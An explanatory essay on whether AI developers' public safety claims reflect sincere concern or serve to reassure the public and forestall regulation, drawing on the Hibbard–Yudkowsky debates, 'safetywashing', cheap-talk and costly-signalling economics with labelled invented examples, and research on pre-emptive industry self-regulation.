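# Are AI developers' safety claims meant to reassure the public or to make AI safe? How to judge

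## The worry that talk of safe AI reassures the public instead of making AI safe

Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that advanced AI could do great harm and that they are working to prevent it. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that its systems are safe, that it gives safety priority, or that it will take stated steps to keep its systems safe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, often make such claims. Daily Sabah reported that in June 2026 both companies were warning about AI that could design its own successors, and both were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks.

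Some critics worry that safety claims mainly reassure the public. People who hear that experts have the problem under control stop pressing for laws, and development goes on much as it would have if nobody had mentioned safety. Whether this worry is justified depends partly on the developer's sincerity, meaning how far its stated concern for safety guides what it does even when that conflicts with its other interests. It also depends on whether the developer's safety measures would be enough to prevent the harm, and a developer can easily be sincere without having adequate measures, or the reverse.

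### The argument in steps

Written out, the worry is an argument with five steps:

1. The public fears what advanced AI might do.
2. Developers say that they are working on safety.
3. People who hear this become less afraid.
4. Legislators feel less pressure to regulate.
5. Development continues without the safety work that the fear would have forced.

This argument does not depend on anyone lying, though it is natural to hear it as an accusation of lying. Only step 2 could involve a lie. Steps 1 and 3 concern the public, and step 4 concerns voters and their representatives, none of whom deceives anybody. Step 5 requires only competition, because a company with impatient investors and no legal duty will do roughly the safety work it would have chosen anyway. The bad-faith version adds to step 2 that the developer speaks in order to bring about step 4, or speaks knowing that it will not do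 the work. Even without that addition, researchers can describe their work accurately and the public can still mistake the existence of a research programme for a solution.

An early case comes from machine ethics, the study of how machines ought to behave towards people. The organisers of a symposium held by AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, called such research "key to alleviating concerns with autonomous systems". They presumably meant that good research would remove the reasons for concern. But newspaper readers may stop worrying when they learn that the research exists, long before it succeeds.

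A person can aim at step 4 in good faith. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, James Hughes (2006) agreed on a public mailing list that people who expected superintelligent machines had given regulation too little attention. Hughes directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours new technology. He wanted its supporters to anticipate calls for a complete ban and to propose moderate rules against hostile uses of AI and runaway AI, so that development could go ahead. He openly stated both aims, reducing risk and making a ban less likely, in a single sentence, though anyone who wanted a ban would still have reason to object.

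The argument is easier to challenge where it makes claims about people other than developers. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and a safety claim made alongside a warning of catastrophe may frighten more people than it reassures. Step 4 has some support from other industries, where voluntary measures have weakened support for laws. Step 5 assumes that, without reassurance, fear would have led to useful safety work and not just bad laws. An early dispute about AI safety centered on this assumption.

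### Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI with goals that benefit humanity. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discusses the idea at nearly book length and, towards the end, argues against regulating Friendly AI.

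Yudkowsky thought that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, and that those researchers would also be the most likely to handle the safety problem. A committee or legislature would enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible, and he believed that the plausible guidelines were the wrong ones. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory design feature called for some "unbreakable" or "absolute" restraint, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. He thought a review board could do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and he weighed that benefit against the chaos the board would cause by imposing its ideas on everyone else.

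He did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could objectively check. He compared Friendliness to modularity, the division of code into self-contained parts. A law could require modular code, but it could only force a programmer who had not grasped the concept to write code that "looks modular, but probably isn't". If Congress tried to legislate Friendliness, he expected the result to be "completely unworkable". He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

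Yudkowsky also wrote that public disapproval would most likely come from a technophobic panic, which would help unworkable policies to pass. If society outlawed AI research or considered it irresponsible, he argued, the leading project would more probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety. On this view step 5 fails, because the work done in response to public fear would not be worth having. The example of modular code shows his fear that laws would produce the appearance of safety without the substance, which is close to the critics' own complaint about talk.

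Bill Hibbard attacked this position in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003; SIAI is the Singularity Institute). He called its neglect of politics a fundamental error and wrote, "History vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals." He granted that many of the researchers would want AI to serve the broad human interest, but argued that they would not be the ones to decide. Wealthy organisations would get their ideas through publication, employment or sale, or governments would seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AI to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop machine. The owners of those computers would set the AI's values, choosing profit if they were corporations and political or military power if they were governments. He argued that only a strong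 public movement could push a government into restraining them, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules, much as governments restrain the makers of cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard's second complaint was that the Institute's guidelines set no rigorous standards for terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", which they used to describe how an AI should learn and revise its own highest goal. Wealthy organisations could therefore define the terms to suit themselves and build AI that served narrow interests while following the guidelines to the letter. He saw a similar gap in the Institute's definition of friendliness, which only an AI that already understood most human minds could apply. Until an AI reached that point, its programmers would choose the values. This complaint applies more directly than the rest of his critique to the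 safety claims of today's companies, because a developer that promises "safety" without naming a standard can decide later what it promised.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He accepted the warning about good intentions and extended it to the intentions and competence of governments. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a corporation that tried to give a powerful AI the goal of profit would be dangerous because it had not understood what it was building. He conceded that the theory was incomplete and that the guidelines lacked the definitions Hibbard wanted. But he had never intended the guidelines to make programmers act against their will, and he saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on someone opposed to it. He also listed and rejected six assumptions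 that he found behind Hibbard's politics, including that officials could look at a design and tell whether it was safe, and that AI would improve gradually across society with no sudden leap by a single project.

The disagreement was therefore at least as much about AI as about trust. If officials can recognise a safe design, the public has something useful to demand. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard 2003), written later in the same exchange, argued that they could. Governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and designers would have to convince inspectors that their work was safe. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and any explosive growth in their abilities, long enough for people to become frightened and for politicians to react. He feared the worst if the public did not insist on regulation, and warned that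 "even generally well-meaning institutions may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives."

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. In a further message under *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second must start with human happiness as the only thing its training rewards. He guessed that N might be 10<sup>15</sup>. Behaviour experts would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. In the less strict version, inspectors would work within the design teams of licensed projects. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and that professionals would have to refine the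 plan.

The draft met the demand for detail. It is less clear that it met the demand for improvement, because a rule precise enough to enforce depends on some theory of what makes AI safe, and the Institute thought the draft's theory would lead to disaster. Hibbard reported that the Institute later derided such proposals in a paper by imagining a system that tiles the universe with little smiley faces. He replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly be worse than ordinary people at telling a human being from a drawing.

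That reply appears in the sequel to his critique, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), which examined the Institute's newer proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would collectively want and then take that as its guide. Hibbard called the proposal an improvement and acknowledged that the undefined terms were gone, but he saw no progress on politics. He found one section confused but took it to mean that the Institute still advised people to ignore the politics of AI design. That left them with nothing to do except give money and time to the Institute in the hope that it would build AI first. He thought it very unlikely that the Institute would beat Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense, and he expected the US government to take over the project if it did.

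The following year, Hibbard objected in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that a conference on superintelligent machines had no speaker who would advocate regulating them. This neglect of regulation lasted. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people who worried about extinction had historically dismissed strategies for actively slowing AI progress, while many of them thought designing a perfectly good AI was a reasonable plan. This bears on step 4 because if the people most alarmed about AI see no use in law, legislators will feel little pressure from them, whatever the developers say.

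Hibbard's 2003 critique does not use the phrase "lip service" or accuse the Institute of saying things it did not mean. It is unclear who first made that charge explicitly against AI developers. Hibbard came nearer to it in an article he submitted to the *New York Times*. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) said that films such as *The Terminator* had frightened the public and that AI experts were "working to calm their fears". Its main example was an AAAI panel that in 2009 had suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Hibbard also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had argued that AI would reflect human values because it would be part of us. Hibbard wanted a public debate that did not rest on assurances that humans are in control.

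This matches steps 1 to 3 fairly closely, and Hibbard clearly feared something like step 5. Yet he treated the people offering reassurance as mistaken, not dishonest. He agreed with them that machines would serve humans, and added only that the machines would not necessarily serve all humans. He also became a research associate of the renamed Institute in December 2012, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his dated list of his writings, which suggests that he didn't consider the Institute a front.

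### Safetywashing

In 2022, a post on a forum for AI alignment research gave this accusation a name, "safetywashing". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. An oil company, for example, may keep a small butterfly reserve and spend far more on advertising it than on maintaining it. Safetywashing means presenting a product, a company or a piece of research as contributing more to safety than it does. The post argued that as alignment attracted money and talent, more people would have an incentive to pass off their work as alignment. One company had already described its project of teaching AI to operate other software as the safest path to general intelligence.

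The word was first proposed in a milder sense than it now suggests. Hotels ask guests to reuse their towels, which saves on laundry costs, and environmentalists call this a classic case of greenwashing. But it probably also saves water, and some of the managers who put up the signs surely care about that.

A longer post in 2023 listed tactics that the word covers. A company might concentrate on whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means that its chatbot is unbiased or polite. It might start a safety team and show it to journalists but give it little power, or it might spread the idea that worries about AI are crazy. The post also listed the harms that follow, two of which match steps in the older argument. One is a false sense of security, which is step 3. The other is that a company has less reason to pay for becoming safe if the public already approves of it for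 being safe, which is a large part of step 5.

Hibbard's complaint about undefined terms also applies to the second of these tactics. The list also gives outsiders something to check, since they can ask how much power a safety team has without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

### Rival readings of safety talk

Unlike the experts Hibbard criticised in 2010, who played down the danger of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic often play it up. This has prompted explanations that weren't needed then.

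The companies say they are sincerely concerned. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that people should want the option to "put your foot on the brake". Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic had proposed a global system for temporarily suspending the most advanced AI development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. It also reported that OpenAI had suggested an international body able to slow development if necessary. Few expect Anthropic's condition to be met, so its proposal commits it to little for now. The proposal could still be sincere, because a company that truly feared losing to a less careful rival would attach the same condition.

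Others still hold the older view that safety claims are meant to reassure the public. TechHQ's *The dangers of AI*, a trade-press article, discussed a team that OpenAI had set up to deal with severe risks from advanced models. The writer did not think it was a coincidence that OpenAI announced the team while governments were taking an interest in the dangers of AI, and suggested that handling the threat in-house would spare the company a financial loss. Stop AI, a protest movement, calls the companies' commitments empty words.

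David Sacks, an entrepreneur who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, sees the same statements as a way to shut out smaller rivals. He accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of pushing for regulation with the hidden aim of sidelining competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. The reasoning is that a large company can afford lawyers, audits and licences that a small one may not be able to.

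OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said that their talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". He thinks the companies were marketing themselves to investors by calming the public.

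The last reading is that talk of safe AI is a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is already here, in job losses, wider surveillance and concentrated power. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has republished part of a *Nature* editorial that makes the argument more fully. The editors wrote that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also wrote that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the Institute's director, said that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

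These readings are worth separating because they lead to different expectations about what a company will do.

| Reading | Who holds it | Conduct it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest concern | The developers themselves | The company accepts real costs for safety, such as a delayed product, and supports binding rules on itself, even when few people are watching |
| Reassurance | Hibbard, of the experts of 2010; TechHQ; Stop AI | Announcements follow public alarm; the company offers voluntary measures in place of law; little money or authority stands behind them |
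| Shutting out smaller rivals | Sacks, LeCun | The company lobbies for rules with high fixed costs and opposes exemptions for small developers |
| Attracting investors | Marcus | Warnings dwell on how powerful the product is and cluster around fundraising; the company avoids commitments that would cut revenue |
| Distraction from present harms | Whittaker, AI Now | The company talks about future catastrophe and ignores or resists rules on surveillance, jobs and market power |

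The two explanations that conflict most sharply are that a developer talks about safety to reassure the public and avoid regulation, and that it does so to obtain regulation that shuts out rivals. They cannot both explain its conduct towards the same bill, although a company could favour a weak law and fight a strict one. Lobbying records therefore provide direct evidence about which explanation is right, and press releases provide almost none.

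Timing is weaker evidence than the critics suppose. A company that wanted to head off legislation would announce a safety team when governments became interested, but so would a company that already planned to build one and now had ministers asking about it. Marcus's suspicion about the IPO has a similar weakness. OpenAI first called for an international AI authority in 2023, about three years before it filed, so the IPO cannot explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why the company raised it again that month.

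The distraction reading also differs from the others because it reaches step 4 without going through step 3. According to the account in *Nature*, the case for regulation can weaken even if the public stays as frightened as ever, because what people fear is now a distant machine and a race against other countries. If that is right, a poll that found the public more afraid of AI than before would not show that the developers' talk had been harmless.

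The readings are also compatible. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described those who warn about AI as deeply divided factions, some alarmed about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and some drawn by business revenue. A single company can employ people from all of these factions. Its chief scientist may be frightened while its marketing department is delighted, and the question of what the company really believes may then have no answer. But outsiders can often find out what the company does when its safety staff and its sales staff want different things.

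### Why motive does not settle the question of danger

Even if executives talk about catastrophe to sell shares or shut out rivals, as several of these readings suggest, the danger may still be real. Some people conclude instead that the catastrophe is only a sales pitch and nobody need worry about it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer them in the online supplement to their 2025 book, which argues that building superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write: "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." The same holds if discussing it is unprofitable. How a very capable machine would behave depends on the machine, so studying executives' motives will not reveal it.

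They also point out that researchers with no corporate incentive were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before the present companies existed, and they say they advised Sam Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI. The warnings therefore cannot have begun as marketing for these firms. This does not show that the warnings are correct. Yudkowsky also has a stake in them, because he has spent his career on the problem at an institute that asks for donations, as Hibbard remarked in 2005. But if motive were enough to dismiss a claim about danger, we would have to dismiss the claims of nearly everyone who has studied the question, including critics who sell books against hype.

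Motive affects how much weight testimony deserves. A person whose only reason for believing in the danger is that a chief executive said so should believe it less after learning that the executive profits from saying it. That person has lost a reason for belief, which leaves the question as open as it was before the executive spoke. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the profit to be made from talk of doom is slight evidence about how far to trust the executives.

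They also describe a case that doesn't fit well with the theory that AI developers talk about extinction to promote their companies. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By their account, when he addressed Congress in 2023, he did not mention that threat and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. If he were using fear of extinction to raise his company's standing, Congress would have been one of the best audiences for it. The omission fits better with the view that he wanted to reassure the public, though he may have left the threat out because he expected politicians to laugh at it.

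### Sincerity and adequacy

Safety measures are adequate if they would be enough to prevent the harm. A sincere developer's measures can be inadequate, and critics of AI safety have often meant this when they seemed to be questioning someone's honesty. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) recounts an attack that year by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on the Singularity Institute. He called it delusional about the rise of AI more capable than humans, which implies that it believed what it said. Yudkowsky had also separated sincerity from adequacy in 2003, when he told Hibbard that the danger lay in accident. He objected to rewarding an AI for human happiness because a well-meaning designer would build such an AI and be horrified by the result.

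A company that doesn't care about safety may still install good safeguards because it fears lawsuits or because a large customer insists on them, and its motive doesn't make them less effective.

A developer's sincerity matters because it is hard to judge safety measures only by whether they work. Nobody can yet say with confidence which measures would be enough for systems far more capable than today's, and much of the evidence is held by the companies. Sincerity helps predict what a developer will do where outsiders cannot check, such as whether it will report an alarming test result or hold back a product when a rival is a month behind. A company that adopted its safeguards only because a customer insisted has no reason to keep them once the customer stops asking.

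The harm at step 5 of the step-by-step argument comes from inadequate safety work, whether or not the developer is sincere. Sincerity can even make that harm more likely, because people discount a salesman's claims more readily than those of a scientist who is clearly worried and sincere. If the scientist's methods are inadequate, the public will be reassured without good reason, and legislators will no longer be under pressure to ask for an outside check on those methods.

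## How much a statement about safety tells you

A developer that cares about safety will usually say so, but one that doesn't care also has good reason to say it. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to AI, such as hiring. They ask what a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and wants something from the listener.

### What cheap talk can convey

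Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can enforce. Farrell (1987) added that the listener cannot verify it, and showed that it can still be useful. He studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If they all enter, they all lose money, so each has some reason to listen when another announces its plans. Talk sometimes helps them avoid entering together, but not always, because each firm would rather be the one that enters.

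*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects some economists' assumption that nobody should ever believe cheap talk, and others' assumption that talk generally leads to good outcomes. Whether a listener should believe a speaker depends largely on how far the two want the same thing. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both sides want the same outcome whatever the facts are, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener does no better than if the speaker had babbled.

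Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled the cases between these extremes. In their model, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and messages tend to be more informative when the speaker's and listener's preferences are more alike.

An example with invented numbers shows why the speaker gives a range. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, so a danger of 60 should bring rules of strictness 60. The developer wants rules 10 points looser than that. If the public trusted exact figures, the developer would understate every figure, and the public would learn to ignore them.

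But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 70. If it says "below", the public sets the rules at 35, the average of the values from 0 to 70. If it says "above", the public sets them at 85. A developer whose model has a danger of 90 wants rules of 80, so it tells the truth, because 85 is closer to 80 than 35 is. A developer whose model has a danger of 50 wants rules of 40, so it also tells the truth. If the developer wanted rules 25 or more points looser than the public did, no dividing line would make its statement credible, and the public would learn nothing.

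A developer that wants light regulation no matter how dangerous its product is cannot reassure a careful listener with words. A developer that admits to a danger is more believable if the admission harms its own interests. According to several rival interpretations of safety talk, it doesn't, because warnings attract investors or help shut out competitors.

### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

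In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how an employer can learn about applicants whose ability it cannot observe before hiring them. In his example, each applicant in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each applicant in a second group is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs someone in the first group *y* and someone in the second *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

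The less productive applicants will not get the education if *y*\* is greater than 1, because it would cost them more than the raise. The more productive ones will get it if *y*\* is less than 2, because it costs them only *y*\*/2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive education was.

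The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants people to believe it is sincere. Let *R* be the reward for winning their trust, which might include lighter regulation, easier hiring and more customers. Let *C*<sub>S</sub> be what an act costs a sincere developer, and *C*<sub>I</sub> what it costs an insincere one. The act separates them when

*C*<sub>S</sub> < *R* < *C*<sub>I</sub>.

An act that meets this condition is a costly signal. The same act can cost a sincere developer less because it values the safety gained. Suppose that delaying a model for six months would lose any developer $500 million in sales (these figures are also invented). A sincere developer values the accidents the delay might prevent at $300 million, so its net cost is $200 million, while an insincere developer bears the whole $500 million. If a reputation for sincerity is worth $350 million, only the sincere developer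 delays. If it is worth $100 million, neither does. If it is worth $600 million, both delay, and the public cannot tell them apart. An act can therefore stop being informative even if its cost hasn't fallen, because trust has become more valuable, as it might just before a vote on a strict law.

The condition also assumes that both kinds of developer gain equally from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a case where the gains differ. It examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a peaceful one does, because it can carry out its plans once they have relaxed. It will therefore accept any up-front sacrifice that a peaceful state would accept. A company would be in a similar position if public trust let it gain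 a commanding lead that it meant to abuse.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI policy. It described four kinds of cost, which differ in when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct changes their size. Patell and Guest have since examined the same four kinds, though only for states that might gain overwhelming power.

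| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Weakness, according to Patell and Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | The damage to its reputation may be small compared with the gain from breaking its word |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities | An aggressive state will pay too, and then do as it likes |
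| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | An aggressive state will accept the payments, which give it no reason to hold back |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some by its later conduct | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | The cost may be too small to matter, and there are few precedents |

### A worked example

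In practice, an act that requires sacrifice rarely separates sincere developers from insincere ones perfectly. Some sincere developers cannot make the sacrifice, and some insincere ones make it anyway. An observer's conclusion should therefore depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the developer is sincere divided by its probability if the developer is not. Multiplying the prior odds of sincerity by this ratio gives the updated odds.

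Suppose that 100 of 200 developers are sincere and 100 are not, so an observer starts at even odds. These numbers and the ones below are invented. If 95 of the sincere developers and 90 of the insincere ones say that safety comes first, then 95 of the 185 who say it are sincere, or about 51%, so the statement barely changes the odds. If 40 of the sincere developers and 8 of the insincere ones take an action that requires a sacrifice, then 40 of those 48 are sincere, or about 83%.

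| What the observer sees | Share of sincere developers | Share of insincere developers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general statement about safety | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| No such statement | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| The costly act | 40% | 8% | 5.00 | 83% |
| No costly act | 60% | 92% | 0.65 | 39% |

If a developer does not perform the costly act, the probability that it is sincere falls somewhat, to 39%. This is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most of the sincere developers did not perform the act either. Silence about safety is stronger evidence than a statement, because few developers of either kind stay silent. An observer might therefore learn little from a company's pledge, but rather more if the company drops it.

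People who start with different estimates of a developer's sincerity can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. A sceptic who begins with a 20% chance that the developer is sincere moves only to 21% after the statement and to 56% after the costly act.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real AI developers. But when people argue about whether an act shows sincerity, they are mostly arguing about the second column, the share of insincere developers that would have done the same thing. A critic who says "they would have done that anyway" is claiming that this share is high.

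### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Evidence that a developer is sincere about safety is harder to fake when an insincere developer would have to give up more to produce it. General statements are the easiest to fake. Dated promises are somewhat harder, followed by disclosures that an outsider can check, binding contracts or laws, and finally forgone revenue, which is the hardest.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. Their examples of what a developer might claim include a promise to follow rules it has already specified for using data, which an inspector with enough access could test. Another example is "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which is so vague that hardly any conduct would clearly break it. The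 recommendation answers part of Hibbard's complaint about undefined terms, and it came partly from inside the industry, since several main contributors worked at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

Anyone can check whether a developer kept a dated promise, such as a promise to publish test results by 1 March. Until then, an insincere developer can get credit for the promise nearly as easily as for a general statement. After that date, the developer has a record of keeping or breaking it. Breaking the promise hurts the developer only to the extent that disappointed people can withdraw something it needs, such as their business or cooperation. Patell and Guest doubt that a bad reputation would restrain a state so powerful that it no longer needed others' cooperation. A company whose customers had nowhere else to go might not worry much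 about its reputation either.

A disclosure that outsiders can check is harder to fake because they may expose it as false. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to disclosure in which the speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. An audience that knows what such a speaker could have shown will treat an omission as bad news. That inference is difficult with AI companies because outsiders often do not know which tests a company ran. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

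One proposal is for independent auditors to examine confidential information, with four levels of assurance defined by how much the auditors must take the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, a disclosure that an outsider has checked is therefore better evidence than an unchecked one, but a determined company could still mislead the checker.

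A binding contract or law lets someone else penalise the developer. An insincere developer will accept it only if it would comply anyway, expects to escape enforcement, or gains more from accepting than it would lose in penalties. Patell and Guest discuss a strict version in which a government places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. Because the evidence of sincerity comes from the developer's choice to bind itself, obeying a law that applies to everyone shows very little.

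Forgone revenue is the hardest signal to fake because the developer has lost the money whatever it says afterwards. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a possible example. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Instead, it gave access to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first.

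This order is only a rough guide, since accepting a law with trivial fines is easier than publishing an embarrassing test result. It also ranks evidence of a company's sincerity, which differs from evidence of what the company will do next. A company that gives up revenue this year can still change its mind next year, though a contract might prevent that.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

A company may sacrifice less for safety than it appears to. If it withholds a model, it may still sell it later, charge selected customers for early access, or benefit from publicity about a product too dangerous to release. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype. Anthropic responded that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the worst vulnerabilities in important software. It also said that Mozilla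 had fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had found in an earlier version.

If those figures are right, the model's abilities were real, and caution about releasing it made sense. But they do not show how much revenue Anthropic gave up, which is what matters for judging its sincerity. If 30% of insincere developers in the worked example would withhold a model for the publicity, instead of 8%, withholding it raises the probability of sincerity to only 57%. Outsiders can also overlook a loss that matters a great deal to a company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

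A precaution says little about a developer's sincerity if the developer had little choice about taking it. OpenAI limited its release of the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it reportedly did so at the request of the US government. If nearly every developer would agree to such a request, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the limited release is almost no evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. The same is true of precautions that a company takes because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. Spence used "signal" for things a person can choose to change, such as education, and "index" for things a person cannot, such as age. A legal duty is closer to an index. An observer can still learn from what a developer does beyond its duty, or in countries where the duty does not apply.

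Observers also tend to treat several signs as independent when they have one cause. Suppose a company sets up a safety team, publishes a policy on dangerous models and invites outside testers, and each act alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the acts were independent, the combined ratio would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and an observer who began at even odds would be more than 99% sure that the company was sincere. But all three may follow from a single decision to look responsible before a parliamentary hearing. If every company that does the first also does the other two, the combined ratio is only 5 and the probability is 83%. Most cases usually fall between these two. If, among companies with a safety team, 90% of the sincere ones and 75% of the insincere ones also publish a policy, the policy raises the probability only from 83% to 86%.

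The worked example also treats a developer as one person who is either sincere or not, although a company's staff and leaders may want different things. If researchers write a safety policy in earnest, but the executives who decide when to release the product regard it as publicity, the policy is good evidence of what the researchers intend but poor evidence of how the company will decide on the release.

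The executives may also leave. Patell and Guest, writing about states, note that intentions can change because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things. They also note that great power may itself make a state more aggressive, and that sums that look very large today might seem trivial if AI brought enormous economic growth. A company that has given up $500 million for safety may not give up $50 billion under a new chief executive.

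## How voluntary measures have held off regulation in other industries

According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, safety claims make the public less afraid, and legislators then feel less pressure to regulate. AI companies haven't made safety claims for long enough to show much about this, but chemical and tobacco companies have, and researchers have studied what happened.

Pre-emptive self-regulation means voluntary measures that an industry adopts to make a stricter law less likely. If these measures remove most of the harm, the public may get nearly all the benefit of a law without having to fight for one. The evidence therefore has to cover both whether the measures make laws less likely and whether they reduce harm.

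### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models pollution control as a contest between firms and consumers. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to enter politics, which takes money and effort because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they enter, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Firms can foresee this, so they may cut just enough pollution at the start that consumers don't find a campaign worthwhile.

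In this model, firms keep consumers out of politics by treating them better, whereas a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make entry less profitable.

Suppose each 1% cut in pollution is worth $1 million to the public and costs the industry $500,000. A law would require a 60% cut, and a successful campaign for it would cost the public $20 million. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the effect of lobbying on how strict the law is.) If the firms make no voluntary cuts, the public campaigns and gains $40 million, which is $60 million of cleaner air minus the cost of the campaign. The firms pay $30 million to comply, plus whatever they spent on lobbying.

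If the firms instead cut pollution by 40% voluntarily, the law would add only another 20%, worth $20 million to the public. The campaign would cost the same amount, so the public has no reason to start one. The public is again $40 million better off, and the firms have paid only $20 million. The air is dirtier than it would have been under the law, but the public is no worse off because it has saved the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and his co-authors worked out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

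The public does worse if campaigning is expensive. If a campaign costs $50 million, a 10% voluntary cut is enough to prevent it. An industry that can make campaigning harder, for example by keeping its data secret or prolonging technical disputes, can therefore prevent a campaign with a smaller cut. The public also does worse if it overestimates what the firms have done. If they claim a 40% cut but make a 10% cut, people who believe them don't campaign, and get a benefit of $10 million when they could have had $40 million. The firms also need to satisfy only those who might campaign, even though people in other countries may bear much of the harm and have no influence on the law.

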